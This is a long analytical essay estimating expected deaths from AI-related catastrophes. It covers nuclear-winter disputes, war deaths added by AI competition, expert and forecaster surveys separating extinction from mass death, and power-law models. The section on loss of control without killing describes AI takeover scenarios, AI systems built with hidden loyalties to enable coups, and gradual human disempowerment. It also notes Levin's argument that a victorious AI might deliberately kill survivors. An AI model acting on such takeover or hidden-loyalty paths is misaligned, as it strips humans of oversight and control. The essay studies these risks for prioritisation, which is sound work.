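Rodriguez's estimate that famine would kill 5.5 billion people in expectation is not independent support for the 5.3 billion, because it assumes a war that produces much less smoke. She expected most of the weapons to land on military targets, which have less around them to burn than cities, so she estimated about 30 million tonnes of soot and only an 11% chance of more than 50 million. On Xia and colleagues' figures, 30 million tonnes would leave about a quarter of humanity without food, or roughly two billion people today. Rodriguez published in 2019, before their study, and used her own judgment to draw a curve relating soot to deaths through a handful of earlier results. Her 90% range was 2.7 billion to 7.5 billion deaths.

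So these two sources do not jointly support Shulman and Thornley's assumption that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least five billion people. Xia and colleagues reach that number only with thousands of warheads on cities, and Rodriguez reaches it at 30 million tonnes only with a steeper curve than theirs. Shulman's own estimate is still in the billions but is lower for other reasons. He expects fewer warheads on average, and he thinks severe nuclear winter is less likely and emergency measures are more likely to prevent starvation.

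### The dispute over nuclear winter

Scientists on both sides broadly agree about what soot would do if enough of it rose high enough, but they disagree about whether that much would rise that high.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, modeled the 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly in the upper air, at about 9 to 13 kilometers, they found climate effects similar to those in earlier studies. They then simulated the fires, which produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot. The vast majority of it stayed below about 12 kilometers, where weather removes it quickly. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

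Alan Robock, Brian Toon and others who had produced the earlier results objected that Reisner's team had modeled the wrong kind of fire. They said the simulated district had too little to burn and too much wind. The simulations also left out the heat that clouds release as they form, which helps smoke rise, and covered only 40 minutes.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and colleagues reported further runs with more fuel and defended their short simulations by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere is produced early. They agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research and that they had not produced a firestorm, a fire so large and intense that it draws in its own winds and drives up a tall column of smoke. They argued that a firestorm was unlikely in the dense centers of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. *The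 Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise attributes the two groups' opposite conclusions to the source of the soot and the type of fire.

Another team, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, modeled the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. According to ZME Science, the team found that fires in dense urban areas would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while suburban fires would have little or no effect.

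That result complicates a common explanation of the dispute. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted them, and he argues that institutional interests have shaped both sides' judgments. But Livermore is also a weapons laboratory. Robock and Toon co-authored the 2022 famine study, so it is not an independent check on their view of the fires.

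The National Academies committee ran no models of its own and gave no death toll. It judged that researchers understand the climate much better than they understand which weapons a country would use, how modern cities burn or how societies would respond, and that the uncertainty grows at each step from the war to its effects. The committee's assumptions make the largest scenarios look less typical. It assumed that countries would fire about half of their weapons and hold the rest in reserve, and its biggest war has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the scenario with 5.3 billion deaths. Ross reports that a United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

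The amount of soot matters even if much of it would rise. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, simulated between 12 million and 24 million tonnes of soot. Over two thirds of it stayed in the lower layers of the atmosphere and disappeared within a year. Doubling the soot from 12 million to 24 million tonnes made the cooling six to fifteen years later three to four times as large, because a bigger mass of soot absorbs more sunlight, warms the air around it and rises higher. At the low end, the world warmed slightly in the first summer.

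Reisner's evidence against nuclear winter is strongest for a war in South Asia fought with 100 small weapons. It applies much less to a war fought with thousands of larger weapons in Europe, North America and China. A reader persuaded by it has reason to lower the expected famine toll of a full exchange, perhaps by a lot, but little reason to set that toll to zero.

### How much emergency food could help

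*Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, by Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), examines the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot. They found that keeping trade going and rapidly producing more foods that can withstand the loss of sunlight might feed the whole world. One such food is single-cell protein, which factories make by growing microbes in tanks. If the world achieved this, famine deaths would fall from more than five billion to nearly none.

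But Rivers and colleagues used an optimization model, which finds the best use of the available resources. It shows what would be possible if governments cooperated and built quickly, but it doesn't predict that they would. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* that a severe loss of sunlight could cut many countries' food imports by 50% to 100%. Countries with a surplus might refuse to sell it because they would not know how long the cold would last.

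*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that the United States could probably feed itself on industrial foods after losing all of its farming, given some advance warning. It assumes today's factories, infrastructure and supply chains. A full nuclear exchange would probably wreck many of them, and the United States would be one of the main targets. Emergency foods look more promising for countries that were not bombed, if someone had built and tested the equipment beforehand. Xia and colleagues doubt that farmers and factories could make all the necessary changes in time for the second year.

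### Counting only the deaths that AI adds

China and the United States could fight over Taiwan for reasons much older than the AI industry. If they did, and both used AI to choose targets, many of the deaths would have happened anyway. The number that belongs in an AI estimate is a difference:

**War deaths due to AI = expected war deaths with AI competition − expected war deaths without it**

Competition over AI could reduce the expected number of deaths if fear of sabotage made governments more cautious or if AI caught false alarms.

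Forecasts of nuclear war give a rough baseline, but none of those below separates out the risk due to AI. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a full-scale war at around 3% over the next century, though their main calculation uses Ord's 5%. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070, which is about 0.26% a year, but their definition includes a war in which two countries each set off only 50 weapons. Rodriguez combined several forecasts to get 0.38% a year for any nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

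The following example therefore uses invented probabilities. It assumes that the chance of a great-power war in the next decade is 5% without AI competition and 6% with it. Of these wars, 80% stay conventional and kill 20 million people on average, 15% involve limited nuclear use and kill 50 million, and 5% become full nuclear exchanges. A full exchange kills 360 million people directly, and another two billion starve. The two billion could be the toll of a war that produces about 30 million tonnes of soot, or the average of a 40% chance that five billion people starve and a 60% chance that nobody does. Without AI competition, the chance of a full exchange is then 0.25% per decade, or about 2.5% per century, which is close to Shulman and Thornley's estimate.

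| Type of war | Probability that AI adds | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.80% | 20 million | 160,000 |
| Limited nuclear use | 0.15% | 50 million | 75,000 |
| Full exchange, direct deaths | 0.05% | 360 million | 180,000 |
| Full exchange, famine | The same 0.05% | 2 billion | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 1% | 142 million on average | 1,415,000 |

One in twenty of the added wars is a full exchange, but full exchanges account for 83% of the expected deaths. Famine alone accounts for 71%. Attributing every great-power war to AI would multiply the total by six, to about 8.5 million. Treating the added 1% chance of war as a chance of extinction would give 80 million deaths, which is 57 times too high.

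Changing the inputs shows which ones matter:

| Change | Expected deaths due to AI |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 million |
| Conventional wars kill 75 million, as the Second World War did | 1.9 million |
| Nobody starves after a full exchange | 0.4 million |
| Five billion people starve after a full exchange | 2.9 million |
| 1% of wars become full exchanges instead of 5% | 0.5 million |
| 10% of wars become full exchanges | 2.6 million |

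(In the last two rows, the conventional share changes to keep the total at 100%.) Nearly quadrupling the toll of conventional war raises the estimate by less than a third, while the uncertainty about famine alone changes it by a factor of seven.

The example so far assumes that AI makes war more likely but no worse. Suppose AI also raises the share of great-power wars that become full exchanges from 5% to 6%. The chance of a full exchange is then 0.36% with AI and 0.25% without it, and expected deaths due to AI double to 2.8 million. This small change has a large effect because it applies to every great-power war, including those that have nothing to do with AI. Faster escalation and weaker deterrence could therefore, even if they start no wars, kill more people in expectation than fights over data centers do.

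Ord's 5% for nuclear war and Christiano's 9% for mass death without a takeover already cover some of these wars, so an analyst who uses either figure should not add a separate entry for wars over AI.

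## Loss of human control without killing

Humans could permanently lose control of their future without a war or massacre. An AI system might take over and leave people alone, a small group might use AI to seize power, or people might slowly lose influence as machines replace their labor. If an estimate includes these outcomes in its probability of catastrophe, it also needs a death toll for them, which may or may not be zero.

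### How people could live on without control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists both human marginalization and extinction as possible results of losing control of AI, but says that losing control would not necessarily be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The report also says that researchers have described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms.

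Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a few people could use AI to take power. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and plots can fail when these people refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. The systems might openly obey one leader instead of the law, or have hidden loyalties built into them. A few people, perhaps the heads of an AI company, might also have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy.

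A coup carried out with AI could kill fewer people than an ordinary one, because resistance would be hopeless. It could also kill more, because machines would fire on a crowd when human soldiers might refuse. Some humans would remain in control, so the coup would not disempower humanity in the strict sense, although nearly everyone might lose any say in the future.

Through gradual disempowerment, people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because they need people. Labor earns about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so firms have to attract human workers and please human buyers. If AI does the work, workers would lose most of that income. Governments would also be freer to ignore their citizens once machines staff the police and the army. Even harmful ideologies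 have so far needed living followers to spread them, but AI systems could spread them instead.

A low death toll is compatible with complete disempowerment. For example, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income might prevent nearly all deaths from poverty without restoring any human control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this policy would make people dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them.

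In a harsher scenario, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop making goods for customers with little money. Entertainment might be nearly free while food is unaffordable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot pay for what they need to survive.

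This might not last long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If billions of people were going hungry, riots or collapsing governments might interrupt that progress.

The word "disempowerment" covers outcomes that differ widely in how well people live. A reader of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* complained that it fails to distinguish a world where humans receive less than 1% of income but live well from one of permanent poverty and oppression. The reader thought the comfortable world was acceptable and more or less the default outcome of AI.

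### Questions that join extinction with disempowerment

The best-known survey of AI researchers does not separate loss of control without killing from extinction either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

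A respondent who answered 5% might have meant a 5% chance that everyone dies, which is 400 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion. Another might have meant a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 4.9% chance of permanent subjection, which is 8 million expected deaths plus any that the subjection causes. The wording also leaves it unclear whether a human dictator with an AI army would count as disempowering "the human species".

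Grace and colleagues put these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and describe the answers as probabilities of extinction in their results table.

Comparing answers to different versions of the question doesn't show how much of the probability is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. The probability of this should be no higher than the probability of AI advances causing those outcomes in any way, but the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. The same thing had happened in the 2022 survey. Different people answered each version, and the wording seems to have affected their answers more than the logical relationship between the questions did.

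Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the question, but researchers still use it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked the audience of an event at Harvard University an adapted version, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 AI models the original question. Almost all of the models named loss of control as the most likely cause, but this doesn't indicate how many people would die. The researchers also caution that the models' answers probably echo published polls in the training data.

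Christiano's 46% chance of an irreversibly spoiled future is just as broad, though he gave mass death its own probability.

### A survey that asked separately

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues came closer to separating the outcomes in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, and asked about extinction and very low well-being separately. They measured well-being on the World Happiness Report's 0-to-10 scale, on which people rate their own lives. Bolivia, the median country, averaged 5.684 in 2020–2022.

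| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction (three routes added together) | 15.5% | 0.06% |
| People survive AI, with well-being below 4 (two causes added together) | 3% | 6.5% |
| People survive AI, with well-being of 4 or more (two levels added together) | 48% | 39% |

These figures are approximate because they are sums of median answers. The concerned group thought extinction was about five times as likely as survival in misery, while the skeptics thought survival in misery was about a hundred times as likely as extinction. Counting the skeptics' 6.5% for survival in misery as extinction would add 520 million expected deaths to a total of about 5 million.

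The miserable outcome can still include deaths, because it covers any future in which the population stays above half its 2023 level. Comfortable disempowerment is also hard to identify in these answers, because a future in which AI ran the world and people rated their lives at 7 would belong in the bottom row of the table, alongside futures in which humans remained in charge.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about control more directly: when would AI dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans in 2023 dominated other species? The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. If those dates mark a roughly even chance, the concerned group gave AI dominance by 2045 about a 50% chance, compared with 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Some participants did not think AI dominance would necessarily be bad.

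The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also has separate questions about harmful AI events and about the chance that large economies slide into authoritarianism. Such a slide might be reversible and have little to do with AI, so the chance of one is only a rough guide to the chance of permanent loss of control.

### An estimate from historical comparisons

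In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the probabilities of human extinction and loss of human control without relying on intuition about AI. He used reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar enough to a new one to suggest a starting probability. His cases included the effect of humans on other species, the power of governments and corporations, earlier inventions, and hazards such as asteroids.

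The mean chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 was about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how the cases were averaged. The mean chance of AI control over the resources that humans now have was about 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff concluded that AI control looked much more likely than extinction, and that existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should fall between the two.

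The 16% to 26% is mostly an expected share of resources. An expected share of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AI controls all resources, or certainty that it controls a fifth of them. In the second case, humans would still have most of the world's resources and might not be disempowered.

Much of the gap also comes from using different cases for the two estimates. Governments and corporations raise the figure for control but have no counterpart in the figure for extinction, which is lowered by asteroids and supernovas that aren't evidence about control. Newly intelligent species are the best test because Freitas-Groff used them for both estimates, and for them the gap nearly disappears. On his weighted averages, they wiped out 6.7% of other species and took 6.0% of their resources.

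Freitas-Groff called the work rough and advised against treating it as the final word. It is useful as an early attempt to estimate the risks of AI control and extinction separately, but it provides only weak evidence of how much those risks differ and no evidence of how many people would die under AI control.

### Zero or indirect deaths

The simplest mortality share to assign these outcomes is zero. By assumption, nobody sets out to kill people. Using zero also keeps the result comparable with a charity's count of children saved from malaria, and avoids inventing a death toll for a kind of society that has never existed.

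A loss of control without killing can still cause deaths. People may die because they lose their income, because no one maintains the systems that keep them alive, or because their rulers imprison them or let them starve. Even a small rise in deaths could add up to a large number if it lasted. About 60 million people die each year. If losing control raised that number by a tenth for thirty years, it would cause 180 million extra deaths, a little over 2% of humanity.

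Evidence from layoffs suggests that losing work has an effect of similar size. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) studied men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs, and its results imply that losing such a job at age 40 shortens life by 1 to 1.5 years. If all of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers lost that much, they would lose 3.5 to 5.25 billion life-years, equivalent to about 90 to 130 million deaths at forty years per death. The comparison is loose because most of these men's neighbors kept their jobs, and an economy run by AI might be rich enough to support everybody but might also support nobody.

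Dictatorships provide evidence about deaths from repression and neglect, but the share of the population killed varies widely. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile killed about 3,000 people out of 10 million, or 0.03%. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed perhaps 30 million people in China, close to 5% of the population, and the Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth or more of Cambodians. An analyst could justify almost any share below a quarter, depending on which regime they chose for comparison.

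A regime's worst years can also give a misleading picture of its effect on mortality. Life expectancy in China rose from around 40 or less in 1949 to about 65 by 1980, despite the famine. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen calculated that democratic India, because its ordinary death rate was higher than China's, had more excess deaths every eight years or so than the famine had caused in China. Sen also argued that functioning democracies with a free press do not have major famines. Both claims can be true, because a government that nobody can remove may run good clinics for decades and still make one catastrophic mistake.

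As Kulveit and colleagues point out, past regimes relied on human workers and soldiers, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime staffed by machines would not face that limit, so past cases may lead us to underestimate how far neglect could go. But such a regime could also be so productive that feeding everyone would take only a tiny part of its output, an option past dictators rarely had.

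If people keep an adequate income, it is reasonable to estimate that between zero and about 2% of them would die. The evidence does not support a single figure for the harsher case, in which people cannot afford food. That case should have its own entry in the outcome mixture, with a probability and a much higher share of deaths, instead of being folded into an average for disempowerment.

### Turning a worse life into deaths

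An analyst could also count the harm to people who survive. A *death-equivalent* is an amount of lost well-being that the analyst treats as being as bad as one death. One formula is:

**Death-equivalents = people affected × (well-being before − well-being after) ÷ (well-being before − neutral point) × (years affected ÷ years of life remaining)**

The neutral point is the level of well-being at which being alive is no better than being dead. Suppose the neutral point is 0 and average well-being falls from 5.684 to 4 for the rest of everyone's life. Each person then loses 1.684 ÷ 5.684, or about 30%, of the value of their remaining life. Across eight billion people, the loss equals 2.4 billion death-equivalents. If people had forty years left and the bad period lasted only ten, the total would be 0.6 billion.

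| Well-being after losing control | Neutral point | Death-equivalents if the change lasts for life |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.4 billion |
| 4 | 2 | 3.7 billion |
| 4 | 4 | 8 billion |
| 7 | 0 | −1.9 billion |

The main argument for this entry is that ignoring decades of misery would be absurd, and that people already weigh deaths against other outcomes. GiveWell, for example, weighs them against gains in income when it compares charities. Greenblatt's wide definition of death also covers some harms other than killing, since it counts people whom an AI alters severely without their consent.

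The results in the table depend heavily on the neutral point, which nobody knows how to measure reliably. The last row shows a deeper problem with the formula. If people lost all control but rated their lives at 7, it would count the event as saving 1.9 billion lives. Comparing the event with a future in which humans keep control and rate their lives at 8 would turn this gain into a loss of one billion death-equivalents. But that loss would come from missing an even better future, and the analyst would have to use the same future as the baseline for extinction and every other entry.

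Life satisfaction ratings may also miss the loss of control itself. Comfortable people might not notice that their votes no longer matter, or might stop minding. An analyst who still considers their situation bad could subtract something for it, but would have no data for deciding how much.

### Medicine that people would have had

AI that remained under human control might cure diseases and so lengthen the lives of people alive now. If a takeover or a coup prevented this, those people would die earlier than they otherwise would have, even if their health was no worse than it is today.

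Suppose the average person has forty years left with today's medicine and would have forty-five with the new treatments. Losing the treatments takes away five of those forty-five years, or 11% of each person's remaining life, which is equivalent to about 890 million deaths. If people would have two hundred years left with the treatments, losing them takes away 160 years, or 80%, which is equivalent to 6.4 billion deaths. A disaster in which no one dies earlier than they would with today's medicine would then look almost as deadly as extinction.

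These lost years matter to anyone who cares about the people now alive. Including them in a lives-saved estimate still causes two difficulties.

People who lost control might still benefit from medical progress. An AI that spared humanity could provide medical care using few of its resources, and a dictator might share new drugs to keep the population content. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect some goods to become abundant as AI speeds up biomedical research. The analyst therefore has to estimate both how much medical progress there might have been and how much of it would be lost.

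The same accounting applies to safety work that slows AI down. If controlled AI would eventually prevent half of the world's 60 million annual deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million deaths that earlier treatments could have prevented. An estimate that counts lost medicine as a harm of disempowerment should also subtract the medicine that safety work delays. Estimates of malaria deaths include neither, so it is clearer to report lost medical progress separately, in life-years.

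### Lives and control as separate results

Kulveit and colleagues would object that all four entries miss the main harm. They think humanity would lose an enormous part of its potential if it could no longer direct resources toward its own ends, even if quality of life did not fall. Someone who agrees may find it perverse to give a program that prevents this loss little or no credit in an estimate.

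The objection is a good reason not to rank programs by deaths alone, but a weaker reason to change the number of deaths. A donor comparing a figure for lives saved with one for mosquito nets will assume that it refers to people who would otherwise have died. If it includes billions of death-equivalents for lost freedom, the donor cannot tell how much of it depends on a forecast of mortality and how much on a judgment about the value of self-government. Kulveit and colleagues could agree with the reader who found comfortable disempowerment acceptable about how many people would die, and still disagree about that value.

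Reporting deaths and loss of control separately avoids confusing the two. Suppose a program lowers the chance that humans permanently lose control to AI without being killed directly by 0.1 percentage points, and that 2% of humanity would die indirectly if this happened. The program prevents 160,000 expected deaths, compared with 8 million if it lowered the chance of extinction by the same amount. The 0.1-point reduction in the chance of losing control is a second result, and donors can decide for themselves how much it is worth.

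## Forecasts that separate mass death from extinction

An outcome mixture needs a probability for each death toll, but most surveys about AI ask for only one probability. A few have asked the same people about several tolls, such as the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity and the chance that it kills everyone. Dividing the second answer by the first gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone.

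### The Oxford survey of 2008

The informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference covered AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median guesses for disasters before 2100. The last column below divides the chance of extinction by the chance of at least a billion deaths.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction, given 1 billion dead |
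|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

Taken literally, these medians imply that any AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone, while nine in ten nuclear wars on that scale would leave survivors. Respondents thought superintelligent AI was much less likely than nuclear war to kill a million people, but five times as likely to cause extinction.

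Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, but some respondents may have left a box blank to mean a probability of zero. If respondents did that more often for extinction than for a million deaths, the extinction medians and the ratios are both too high. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and in 2008 they had very little evidence about what advanced AI would be like.

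### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so for dates after 2030, Hadshar explains, the organizers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

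The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table combines the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for nuclear weapons and the pathogen figures in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* All figures are medians for 2100, and the experts in each row specialize in that risk.

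| Cause | Group | More than 10% dead | Extinction | Extinction, given more than 10% dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
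| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely to end in extinction as a nuclear one. The experts' ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk was also much higher for AI than for nuclear weapons. The comparison with pandemics is less clear, because the experts' ratio was even higher for engineered pathogens than for AI. Only seven biorisk experts answered those questions after the tournament, so one or two people could have changed the result substantially.

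The participants' arguments help explain the gap between AI and nuclear war. Many said that killing even a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons would take a very large attack on cities or a severe nuclear winter. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would aim a warhead at an isolated Pacific island. Skeptics similarly argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others answered that an AI might use up resources people need or make the Earth too cold to live on, which would kill islanders along with everyone else.

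The ratio for AI also rises with time. Among superforecasters it is 1% for catastrophes by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. Among AI experts it is 6%, 22% and 25%. Subtracting the 2050 figures from the 2100 figures gives a rough ratio for the second half of the century alone, which is 25% for superforecasters and 27% for experts. The two groups therefore nearly agree on how often an AI catastrophe in that period would kill everyone, although their estimates of how likely such a catastrophe is differ by a factor of five.

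### How far to trust the ratios

A ratio of two medians may not match what most forecasters believe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.5% chance of extinction, a second gives 10% and 0.1%, and a third gives 20% and 10%. The medians are 10% and 0.5%, which gives a ratio of 5%, although two of the three forecasters think half of all catastrophes would cause extinction.

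The wording of the question may distort small probabilities more than large ones. In a public survey alongside the tournament, people who gave extinction risks as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and asked whether experts were anchoring too. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested this. If percentages lead people to give higher answers, they probably inflate 0.38% more than 2.13%, and the true ratio of the first to the second would be lower than 18%.

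The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction from AI as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of argument.

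People who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower ratios of extinction risk to catastrophe risk. The top fifth of superforecasters by that measure put AI catastrophe at 1.82% and extinction at 0.088%, a ratio of 5%. The ratio for the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, was 8%. Hadshar notes that this skill may be linked to accuracy on short-range questions, but warns that superforecasters are a small social group and may simply know one another's opinions.

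### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, it asked again about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

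| Median expert's chance that AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

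This question has only one threshold, so the share of catastrophes that end in extinction has to come from another source. The tournament's AI experts implied a share of one quarter. If that held in the rapid scenario, there would be a 2.5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 7.5% chance of mass death with survivors.

Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to give the rapid scenario considerable weight. AI reached the virology milestone in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey years before they expected. Both superforecasters and experts also underestimated progress on the tournament's early AI questions. Superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given 24.6%, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

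This is evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive and only indirectly about how many people it would kill. But when the organizers asked forecasters to assume that AI could fully replace human labor by 2070, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Faster progress could also raise the ratio for the next few decades, if the forecasters gave later catastrophes a higher ratio because they expected AI to be stronger by then.

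*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey, of 272 experts, covering 24 kinds of AI risk. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that, without action over the next five years, the experts thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. The number fell to five if people took pragmatic precautions. But a catastrophic outcome can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Because this definition includes both a stock market crash with no deaths and human extinction, the survey's probabilities cannot supply weights for a count of deaths.

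Metaculus covers more thresholds but has less control over who answers. A user named Tamay opened the question *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* in 2018, and 413 forecasters put the chance of such a fall within any five-year period at 35%. That is more than double the 15% the expert panel gave for a catastrophe from any cause, even assuming rapid AI progress.

The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on Metaculus collects forecasts of how bad a catastrophe would be. If AI causes one, forecasters give a 30% chance that the population falls by 95% or more. The figure is 5% for a nuclear catastrophe and, in another question from the series, 7% for a biological one.

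If a global catastrophe occurs, Metaculus forecasters also give a 22% chance that nuclear war would be the cause and a 27% chance that AI would be. Multiplying the answers for AI gives 0.35 × 0.27 × 0.30, or a 2.8% chance that AI kills nearly everyone by 2100. The forecast on a separate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), is 2%. The two are close, though a 95% fall in population would still leave about 400 million people, far more than 5,000.

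Other answers on the site are hard to reconcile with each other. Metaculus' *If there's a nuclear conflict involving >1,000 detonations, will humanity be extinct* lists a 57% chance of more than four billion deaths within ten years, a 37% chance that fewer than 400 million people are alive fifty years later, and a 4% chance of extinction. Even allowing for the longer period, that 37% is consistent with the 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe kills 95% of people only if wars with more than a thousand detonations make up about one in seven nuclear catastrophes or fewer. Different people answered each question, and people forecasting for points have little reason to take extinction seriously, because they could not receive points after it.

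### A power law or two peaks

Some analysts expect deaths from AI to follow a power law, the same pattern as the Pareto distribution for epidemics. The chance that a disaster kills at least a share m of humanity is then

**P(share ≥ m) = P(share ≥ m₀) × (m₀ ÷ m)^α**

where m₀ is some smaller share and α measures how quickly larger disasters become rarer. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster 10^α times less likely, so smaller disasters account for most expected deaths if α is above 1, and larger ones if it is below 1.

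The case for a steep power law starts from history, in which wars and epidemics killed a few percent of humanity far more often than they killed a third, and none came close to killing everyone. Higher death tolls are harder to reach because the remaining people are more isolated or better prepared. On this view, AI is one more source of disasters, and anyone who expects it to break the pattern should explain why. Levin argues for two peaks, at almost no deaths and at almost everyone dead, because an AI that had defeated humanity, unlike a disease, could deliberately go on until it had killed the last survivors.

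The pathogen forecasts are the best test of a power law, because forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that more than 1% of people would die. For engineered pathogens, superforecasters gave 4% at that threshold and 0.8% at the 10% threshold, so they considered a death toll ten times as large to be one-fifth as likely. If the same power law continued, the probability of extinction would be about 0.16%, but they gave 0.01%, about one-sixteenth of that. The biorisk experts gave 10.25% for the 1% threshold, 3% for the 10% threshold and 1% for extinction, which is close to a single power law.

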